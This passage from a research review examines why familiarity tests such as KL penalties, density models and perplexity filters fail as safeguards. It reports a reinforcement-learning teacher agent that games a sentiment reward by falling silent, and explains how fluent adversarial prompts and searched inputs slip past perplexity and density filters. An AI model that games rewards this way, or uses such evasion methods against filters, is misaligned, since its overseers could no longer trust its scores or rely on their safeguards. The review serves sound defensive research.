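The amount of training data does not appear in the formula either. It matters only because more data uses up the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the largest safe budget can rise only extremely slowly with more data. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching step $T$ is always unprecedented, and describing that event takes about as many bits as describing $T$. Step 1,000,000,000 is much easier to describe than step 738,205,194, and some round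 number always lies ahead. However, the next very round number may be a long way off, so an agent that runs only briefly might meet no event that simple. Cohen and colleagues point to driverless cars as a practical parallel, since new road conditions keep turning up even after enormous amounts of data.

Real imitators may have the opposite problem and be too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied neural networks that imitate experts at simulated movement and hand-control tasks. The spread of the networks' predictions shrank away from the demonstrations, when it should have grown. For bell-curve policies, the KL penalty includes the term $(\mu-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma_0^2$, where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the average actions of the agent and the imitator, and $\sigma_0$ is the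 imitator's spread. If the two averages differ by 0.1, shrinking the spread from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this term from 0.5 to 50 nats. The penalty then pushes the agent strongly towards the imitator's average action, which is a poor guess away from the demonstrations.

An imitator that is overconfident in situations unlike the demonstrations holds the agent to actions that may be wrong. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations, and their agents learned much better. But Cohen and colleagues' agent exploits this kind of uncertainty, which leaves it free to do things the person being imitated would never do. Experiments are needed to show which of these problems a language model has.

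### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the best available at the time and is now several generations old. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and the agent, whose base policy was also Mixtral, played the teacher. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

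The researchers first tried the standard penalty per token but could not find a good setting. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They instead built a policy that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

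The teachers drifted towards saying nothing. If the student also says nothing, the classifier treats the empty reply as neutral and gives it 0.5, and the exchange uses very few tokens. For example, if a normal exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 and scores 0.5, a 256-token conversation has room for 6 normal exchanges totalling 5.4, or 32 silent ones totalling 16.

Silence caused a large divergence from Mixtral only at the start. Once a few turns were empty, Mixtral predicted more empty turns, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for that switch or for reliably keeping the student quiet, but the agent used nearly all of it to move in the same direction.

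With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often a teacher in real conversations repeatedly says nothing in answer to a student's remarks, but they doubt that it happens in even one of 22,000. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the human text that Mixtral imitates, as we would expect from the button example.

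Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. The researchers retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The agent had to use divergence only once to enter the silent pattern, and then had longer to benefit from it. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is low, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

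GPT-3.5-turbo, another old model, then compared pairs of conversations without knowing the reward:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

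More optimisation made the teacher's behaviour worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say it does not directly confirm the theorem because the base model and the training process were both too weak. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator. In the theorem, the agent's new behaviour is simple because "maximise the reward" takes few bits to describe. Silence is simple for a different reason, and it happens to score well under this particular reward. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment does support the middle step of the argument, that a predictor leaves some probability on simple behaviour that people do not show, and an optimiser can find and amplify that behaviour without moving far from the predictor.

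### When rare, enormous rewards cost almost nothing

The teacher's reward could never exceed 1 per reply. Kwa and colleagues study what happens when a reward has no such ceiling. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error, and find that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that a draw $Y$ exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. However small the rate $t>0$, the ratio

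$$\frac{\Pr(Y>x)}{e^{-tx}}$$

then grows without limit as $x$ increases.

If the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. Such a policy aims for extremely high rewards, but rarely. For example, to bring its average reward above 10, an agent can earn at least $r$ with probability $10/r$ and otherwise behave like the base policy. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for two base policies, a heavy-tailed one whose reward exceeds $r$ with probability $1/r^2$ and one without a heavy tail, whose reward exceeds $r$ with probability $e^{-r}$.

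| Reward $r$ | How often the agent seeks it | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed column, the agent behaves like the base policy 99.999% of the time and produces nonsense with a huge score in the remaining cases. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can be only slightly more useful than the base policy itself. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. But they also prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true utility grow without limit if the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit.

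A quantiliser has a version of the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyse an optimiser that accepts only outcomes with a reward above some threshold. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average utility back down to that of the base policy. A quantiliser with a very small $q$ could therefore do no better on average than the base policy, while its limit on harm becomes looser.

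The reward models tested look light-tailed. Two open reward models scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and one of them also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions were close to a bell curve, though one set of random strings was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found an input that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

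This makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models. Kwa and colleagues add that the dangerous policies are only one family among many that score well, and that training may not find them. A bounded reward would rule them out. But light tails block only one way to get around the penalty. Kwa and colleagues expect the independence assumption behind their reassuring result to fail in practice, and the silent teacher went wrong even with a bounded reward.

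### What KL penalties achieved in 2026

Recent experiments suggest that a KL penalty is often either too weak to prevent over-optimisation or too strong to allow learning. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The reward was therefore correct, but after a while the model's score on training problems kept rising while its score on a separate competition test fell. The researchers then resumed training from the model's best version, adding a KL penalty for diverging from it. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

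The researchers attribute the failure partly to the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty grows when an agent does what the base policy rarely does, but grows little when the agent stops doing things the base policy often does. Suppose a model uses ten methods of solving a problem equally often. If an agent keeps one and drops the other nine, the penalty is only $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite. In the experiment, a stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence in the usual direction but had much less effect on the reverse. The researchers prevented the decline by adding to each batch of attempts a correct answer drawn from the earlier model, so that training kept rewarding the established methods.

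Some developers now use very little KL penalty or none. Huang, Wu and colleagues note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a penalty weight of 0.001, and that the popular training algorithm DAPO omits the penalty. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 statement that all leading language models use this kind of penalty is therefore no longer true.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model also cannot supply safety that the starting model lacks. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small reasoning model refuse harmful requests. The model gave unsafe responses in 15.4% of test runs. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward and a KL penalty left the rate at 15.2%, which is well within the margin of error. The researchers also tried a method that makes random changes to the model's weights and moves towards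 the changes that score well. This reduced the rate to 13.8%, or to 9.9% when they also anchored the weights to their starting values.

It is unclear how much the KL penalty contributed to the unsafe responses. If every request had the same 15.4% chance of an unsafe response, eliminating those responses would add only 0.17 nats of KL divergence per response. Where the model almost always complies with a harmful request, refusing would add much more. Latif and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the training method, since the reinforcement-learning run used 1,000 prompts and the others 30, with different numbers of attempts. They also trained each version only once.

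### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the base policy with a *pessimistic* imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in 2022. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its candidate models. The pessimistic one keeps only the most plausible candidates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

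Suppose three candidates remain, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Ordinary average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stop | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.15 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.25 |

An agent that presses the button every time has a KL divergence of only 3.4 nats from the base policy when that policy is the ordinary average. The divergence becomes infinite with the pessimistic imitator as the base policy, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the person pressing the button.

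A parameter $\alpha$ decides how many candidates stay in the set. The imitator ranks them by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The minimum can then never exceed the person's real probability for any action, which gives

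$$D_{KL}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; D_{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$$

where $\nu_\alpha$ is the pessimistic imitator and $\mu$ the person. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, which is the link that the button example broke. If the person never does something, an agent with a finite budget never does it either.

The guarantee covers only things the person would never do. If the person does something once in a thousand times, the guarantee does not stop an agent with enough budget from doing it every time. Harmful behaviour that is common, like the unguarded memory allocations in human code, uses little of that budget.

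The agent must also be allowed not to act, since in an unfamiliar situation the candidates may disagree about everything. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, because the sum of its cube over all time steps is finite. The agent could still ask many times. If the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, that sum would be finite, and the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

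Nobody can build this imitator yet. Like Solomonoff induction, it requires weighing every possible program, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate this with a practical amount of computing is an open question. The set must also include extremely implausible candidates, because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than the true model's starting weight, which is about $10^{-301}$ if that model takes 1,000 bits to describe. A handful of separately trained networks could stand in for the set, but the guarantee fails if they all share a mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this substitute where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. In CoinRun, disagreement between separately trained models was no better than chance as a signal to ask for help.

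*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead puts the caution into the agent's beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward, $-L$, possible. Once it has seen consistently high rewards, it becomes reluctant to try new schemes. If $L$ is 1,000, for example, a 0.2% chance of that outcome is an expected loss of 2, more than the agent could gain in any single step. This caution depends on the agent's ordinary behaviour already being well rewarded.

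## Inputs that an attacker has made to look ordinary

Reinforcement learning can find harmful behaviour that a base policy rates as only slightly unusual. An attacker outside the system can search in a similar way, trying inputs until one makes the system fail. An *adversarial input* is one chosen to make a system err. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for people to notice, which an image classifier confidently mislabels.

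Several defences assume that adversarial inputs have low density under a model of the training data. If this were always true, a familiarity test could reject them without any information about the attack. But density models can be wrong, and some assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. Even with a perfect density model, the test could miss adversarial inputs if a classifier can fail on inputs that have high density.

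### Errors on the data surface

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset whose density they knew exactly. Its points lie in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier's task is to predict which sphere a point is on. The points are spread evenly, so all points on the same sphere have equal density. A perfect density test would flag any point off both spheres, but could never flag a point on one of them.

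The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, and they estimated its error rate to be below 1 in 10 million. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and searched for errors without leaving its surface. The nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average, which is very close for this dataset. The outer sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Each error had exactly the same density as the point where the search began. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although some may have existed.

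A simpler network shows how such errors can coexist with near-perfect accuracy. It places a point on the inner sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ are learned numbers. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 numbers were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 1 in $10^{20}$. For a random point on the inner sphere, the squared coordinates are all around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. Now take a point whose whole length lies along one coordinate with an $\alpha_i$ of 1.2. The sum is 1.2, and the network puts the point on the wrong sphere. Random sampling would practically never produce such a point,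 but a search can head straight for it.

### Why a rare error can be close to almost everything

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this closeness does not depend on the type of classifier. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, $p$ its accuracy there, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions,

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

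where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The argument has four steps.

1. Among all error sets of a given size, the one that lies farthest from the average point is a single round cap at one pole. This is a known geometric result.
2. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so any one coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$.
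3. A cap that covers a share $1-p$ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of only $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$ above the equator.
4. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so they are about that far from the cap.

Leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives these distances in 500 dimensions:

| Error rate | $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
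| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 9.26 | 0.41 |

Errors are 100,000 times rarer in the second row than in the first, but the distance is only slightly more than twice as large. The theorem limits this distance for any classifier that makes errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the spheres, and the networks' errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

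The theorem is about spheres, and on real data a model's errors can lie farther from typical inputs. For the MNIST digits, the researchers constructed a region that holds 1% of the images but lies an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the data therefore does not require the network's errors to be so close, and other researchers had already made digit classifiers harder to fool without reducing their error rate on ordinary images.

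### A model with the right symmetries

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, argue that the spheres network failed because it lacked something a better model could have. They work with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data. Where the networks disagree, the average is unsure. Gal and Smith prove that an idealised network of this kind has no adversarial inputs if it meets two conditions:

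- It treats two inputs alike whenever the data distribution does. For the spheres, this means that rotating a point makes no difference.
- Its uncertainty rises fast enough as inputs move away from the training data.

The proof starts with a training example that the model classifies correctly and with full confidence. The model's output changes continuously, so the model stays confident and correct within a small ball around the example. The first condition extends this to every transformed copy of the example. The second condition makes the model unsure outside all these balls. The model therefore either classifies an input correctly or is unsure about it.

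A model that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on the spheres correctly, because rotated copies of that point cover the whole surface. Any adversarial inputs would then have to lie in low-density regions, where a perfect familiarity test would catch them. A Bayesian network without this built-in symmetry would also avoid confident errors, but only by rejecting almost every point it had not seen.

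For photographs, nobody can list all the changes that leave the content the same. The second condition is also very demanding, because the network must be uncertain everywhere except where the proof already guarantees a correct answer. Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a network exists.

Their experiments give the idea some support. They trained a small network on artificial images of digits with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate known method for Bayesian networks. A strong attack changed its answer in 14% of cases, not much more than the 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. But the method is too slow for large networks. Dropout, a faster approximation, left "holes" far from the training data where the network was confident without good reason. On photographs of cats and dogs, the uncertainty estimates of a single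 dropout network separated adversarial images from ordinary ones with a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Five such networks together scored 0.77.

A later paper, *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), reports much less encouraging results. Fairly simple attacks defeated Bayesian networks trained with each of four methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Detection by uncertainty failed even when the attacks were designed only to change the label, not to evade the detector. The paper also re-examines earlier reports of robustness, including one by Smith and Gal, and traces their good results to implementation errors. The theorem still holds for networks that meet its conditions, but the networks that people can build evidently do not meet them.

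The same study found that an attacker can also make a familiar image look unfamiliar, so that a Bayesian network rejects it. If a system stops or calls a person when an input seems strange, an attacker could use this to keep the system from working, or to overwhelm the people on call, without getting a harmful input past the test.

### Changes that point off the data surface

Another reply to the spheres result is that real data have a different geometry. The inner sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so thousands of directions lead off the surface they lie on. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls the number of these directions the *codimension*. It argues that a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just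 beside it, because training provides no examples off the surface.

They tested this with two circles, of radius 1 and radius 3, placed in spaces with more and more unused dimensions. They trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle, attacked them, and measured how closely each attack's change to the input lined up with the directions that lead straight off the circle. The last column below shows the calculated alignment for random changes.

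| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of straight off | Random changes within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

With few unused dimensions, the attacks move off the surface clearly more than random changes would. With 500 unused dimensions, they do so slightly less than random changes would, because almost every direction leads off the surface anyway. In both cases, a good density model should detect most of these changes.

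The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they sample their surfaces at different densities. A thousand points cover a circle densely, but 50 million leave a 499-dimensional sphere almost empty. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees assume dense sampling, and the number of examples this requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface. For a square with sides of length 20, a regular grid needs about 200 examples to put every point within a distance of 1 of an example. For a 20-dimensional cube with the same side length, it needs about $10^{33}$.

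In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that the small photographs in one class of CIFAR-10 vary in about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. No image collection comes close to densely covering a surface with that many dimensions. They also measured the set of images that an ordinary network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. By the measure that gives 10 for photographs, this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. The network therefore classifies vast numbers of images as cats with high confidence when people see only noise, and the set for cats is so large that any photograph of a dog lies close to it.

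Across 18 networks, the ones that were harder to fool had confident regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust network's regions had far more dimensions than the photographs do. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that connect images with text, where adversarial images shift the model's internal representation in directions in which clean images rarely vary.

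Given these findings, a density test has a good chance against an attacker who does not know about it. But an attacker who knows about the test can search only among inputs that it accepts, as Gilmer and colleagues searched only on the sphere.

### Density tests for images

An early defence, *PixelDefend* (2017), used a density model called PixelCNN to repair images instead of rejecting them. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the defence assumes that adversarial images lie where the training distribution has low probability. It looks for a more probable image close to the input and passes that image to the classifier. PixelCNN later turned out to suffer from the likelihood paradox.

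PixelDefend's developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 3.1% of its range. They had dismissed attacking the defence and the classifier together as too hard to compute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out such an attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and it reduced accuracy to 9% on a classifier that scored 95% on clean images. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to a classifier already trained on adversarial images.

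More recent tests compare a group of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. They shuffle the two groups together many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, which puts a firm limit on false alarms. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that an earlier test of this kind detected 91% of groups of 100 adversarial images, but only 59% of groups of 20. Their own test also measures how widely the images' features are spread and how they respond to added noise. It detected nearly every group of ten when the changes were no more than 1.6% of the range of pixel values. It also remained effective against an attack designed to defeat it.

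However, the experiments did not test groups in which less than a fifth of the images were adversarial, and an attacker can send a smaller share. The limit on false alarms applies only while ordinary images keep coming from the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the incoming images can also set off the test.

### Perplexity filters for text

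For text, the usual familiarity score is *perplexity*. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter rejects prompts that score above some threshold. Such filters looked promising because early software for attacking language models produced gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of the strings from one such attack had a perplexity above 1,000.

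Newer attack software can produce fluent text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested detectors on 1,012 hostile prompts and 1,012 harmless ones, using six open language models that are now a few generations old. They chose harmless prompts to match the perplexity of the most fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity then scored between 0.46 and 0.51 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance. The matching guarantees this result, so it does not show how well a perplexity filter would work on everyday traffic, where most harmless prompts might have lower perplexity.

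Other signals were still useful for detection. Measuring a prompt's most surprising short stretch, rather than its average surprise, scored 0.77 to 0.91 with the best stretch length for each model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector, which tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token and adds up any sustained rise above its normal level, scored 0.82 to 0.91.

These scores still mean many false alarms. For one model, Llama-2-7B, the published figures imply roughly the following rates at the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms:

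| Detector | Hostile prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Most surprising stretch of 15 tokens | 83% | 42% |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector | 84% | 22% |

If 4% of all prompts were hostile, about six in seven of the better detector's alarms would be false. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore suggest using it to decide which prompts a guard model should check. In a simulated stream of mostly harmless prompts, this cut the guard model's work by 17% to 22% without reducing overall detection quality. But a hostile prompt that looks ordinary never reaches the guard model, which is the only part of the system that evaluates a prompt's meaning.

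This detector is built for text that software has added to a request. Other hostile prompts are written entirely in normal prose, and the harm lies in what they ask for. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on 100 prompts of this kind with six open models and five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, and the model complied with the hostile request in 346 (11.5%). The success rate without any defence was 13.3%, but the filter cannot have caused the difference, since it flagged nothing. The prompts came mostly from public sources, and they passed because they were fluent, though nobody had adjusted them to get past this filter.

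This contradicts Ganguly and colleagues' claim that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work, at least when perplexity is the measure. It does not test their system, since a fluent request for something dangerous might still differ greatly from every prompt in the system's collection of acceptable prompts.

### The attacker decides how often the rare error occurs

An error rate measured on ordinary inputs is an average over the distribution that produced them. An attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. If a share $a$ of all inputs comes from an attacker whose inputs succeed with probability $s$, and the system fails on a share $\epsilon$ of the rest, the overall failure rate is

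$$(1-a)\,\epsilon + a\,s$$

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and fails on 1 in 10 million ordinary ones. Without an attacker, it fails about once every ten days. If an attacker finds one input that always causes a failure and sends it 1,000 times a day, the system fails about 1,000 times a day, or 10,000 times as often as before. Making ordinary errors a hundred times rarer would barely change that rate, because the attacker's input causes almost all the failures.

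A low error rate makes failures harder to find by luck. Someone trying random inputs would need 10 million attempts on average. But Gilmer and colleagues' search on the spheres took at most 1,000 steps from each starting point, because the network's output showed which way to move. An attacker who cannot see inside the system gets less guidance, but often needs to find only one working input, which they can then reuse.

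A detector that catches 84% of hostile prompts stops most single attempts. But if an attacker makes ten attempts and each has an independent 16% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.84^{10}$, or 83%. Real attempts are not independent, because the operator may block the account after the first alarm and the attacker may learn from each refusal.

Ordinary training minimises average loss, so it does not reliably reduce the worst errors. Gilmer and colleagues started their simpler network from settings that classified every point on both spheres correctly. As they trained it, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial inputs.

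Assurance against an attacker has to cover every input in some stated set. For images, researchers often use *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change up to a fixed size. Nobody can try every change, so they run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper limit, since a better attack might cause more errors. According to Feng, Rudner and colleagues, training on adversarial images is the only method whose measured gains have lasted. Mathematical certificates can prove robustness without relying on attacks, but so far only for much smaller changes.

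Even a sound guarantee covers only the set of changes it was defined for. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests of a leading digit classifier trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. Its accuracy fell to 35% under an attack limited by the overall size of the change, and to zero under one limited by the number of pixels changed.

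## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, a system failed on something that a familiarity test had passed or would have passed. The cases differ in which of the argument's four premises was false: measurement (the score tracks resemblance to the training data), harmlessness (what was common in the data was harmless), persistence (staying familiar now leaves a way to stay familiar later), or no selection (nobody picks inputs or actions because they pass the test).

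| Case | Failed | Held | Evidence | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Persistence | Harmlessness: the recordings contained few failures | A planner that knew the exact densities still walked into a dead end | A score for the least familiar moment ahead |
| Image model | Measurement | No selection: nobody chose images because they passed | House numbers outscored the training photographs | Features from a separate network, at least on easy pairs |
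| Game-playing agent | Measurement, for the one detail that mattered | Harmlessness: running right was correct in training | Detectors of unfamiliar screens did no better than random requests for help | Moving the coin in 2% of training levels, for the most part |
| Code assistants | Harmlessness | Measurement | Known bugs and their fixes had almost the same likelihood | Specialists' rules, in part; proofs, for properties someone has stated |
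| Driving systems | Harmlessness | Measurement, as far as anyone can tell | By Tesla's count, 0.5% of people stop fully at stop signs | Extra training on full stops, in part |
| Language-model agent | No selection, helped by small errors in the imitator | Harmlessness: human teachers rarely fall silent | An agent within 10 nats of its base model learned to say nothing | Nothing yet in practice; a pessimistic imitator in theory |
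| Attacker's inputs | No selection | Measurement: the density on the spheres was exact | A search found errors with the same density as ordinary points | Training on adversarial images, in part; proofs, for small changes |

Here a premise "held" if it was true, or probably true, and the system failed anyway. Not every premise applies to every case. For example, persistence cannot fail for an image classifier, because its answers don't affect the next image.

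The row for the game is the most debatable. A screen with a misplaced coin resembles the training screens in almost every pixel, so one could say that the detectors measured resemblance correctly but that resemblance was the wrong thing to measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check for pictures that look ordinary but that a model gets wrong. The check discards an answer if the model's internal representation lacks the features its answers normally rely on. This would probably not have helped in CoinRun, where the agent relied on the wrong features from the start.

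For both the language-model agent and the code assistants, the likelihood of a piece of text depends on the text before it, a shared feature not shown in the table. Once the silent teacher had left a few turns empty, further silence drew almost no penalty. Coding agents likewise wrote insecure code more often in projects that already contained some. A system that adds to its own context can therefore make a bad habit familiar by repeating it. The hopping robot could not make its habits familiar this way, because its recordings fixed the density of every state in advance.

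### Why no single repair covers them

A density model that gave house numbers the near-zero density they should have would fix the image case, but not the code case. Where most memory allocations in the training data lack a guard, a better model would only estimate more accurately how common the flaw is. The same problem arises when rolling through stop signs is common in the training data.

Even for images, a model that fits the training data better is not always better at spotting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues show this with two bell curves of width 1, one for familiar values centred on 0 and one for unfamiliar values centred on 2. Under the correct density, a random familiar value scores higher than a random unfamiliar one 85.5% of the time. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes its fit terrible but raises this figure to 92.1%. The correct model gives a familiar value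 of −2 the same low score as an unfamiliar value of 2. The wrong model gives larger values lower scores, which happens to suit this problem because the unfamiliar values tend to be larger.

Li and colleagues found the same thing with real data. They fitted a density model to the features that a classifier had extracted from ImageNet photographs, then made the fit progressively worse, and detection improved at every step.

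The relevant quantity for detecting an unfamiliar input is the ratio of its likelihood under the unfamiliar distribution to its likelihood under the familiar one. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend such ratios as a principled method rather than a mere fix, but using one still requires guessing what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

Labels of harm can distinguish a bug from its fix or a rolling stop from a full one, which density cannot, but they are less useful than density for inputs unlike anything people have labelled. Even labels for unfamiliarity can be narrow. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to keyboards and porcupines.

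Using both methods works better than using either alone until something searches for inputs that pass both. Suppose a density test and a harm classifier each miss 1% of harmful inputs, and their mistakes are independent. Then only one harmful input in 10,000 passes both. But an attacker who tries 10,000 random harmful inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and an attacker who learns from each attempt needs fewer.

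The silent teacher found behaviour that did well on two tests at once, closeness to a model of human text and a classifier's score. The remedies for selection therefore have to limit the search itself, as quantilisers do by capping how much more likely any action can become, or cover every input in some stated set, as proofs do.

Fixing one premise can also make another failure worse. Scoring by the least familiar moment ahead solved the robot's persistence problem, but if the recordings were full of falls, the same score would favour lying on the floor.

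### How much harm a perfect filter leaves

Familiar inputs usually cause some harm, so the premise that they are harmless is usually true only to a degree. How much a filter helps depends on how that harm compares with the harm from unfamiliar inputs.

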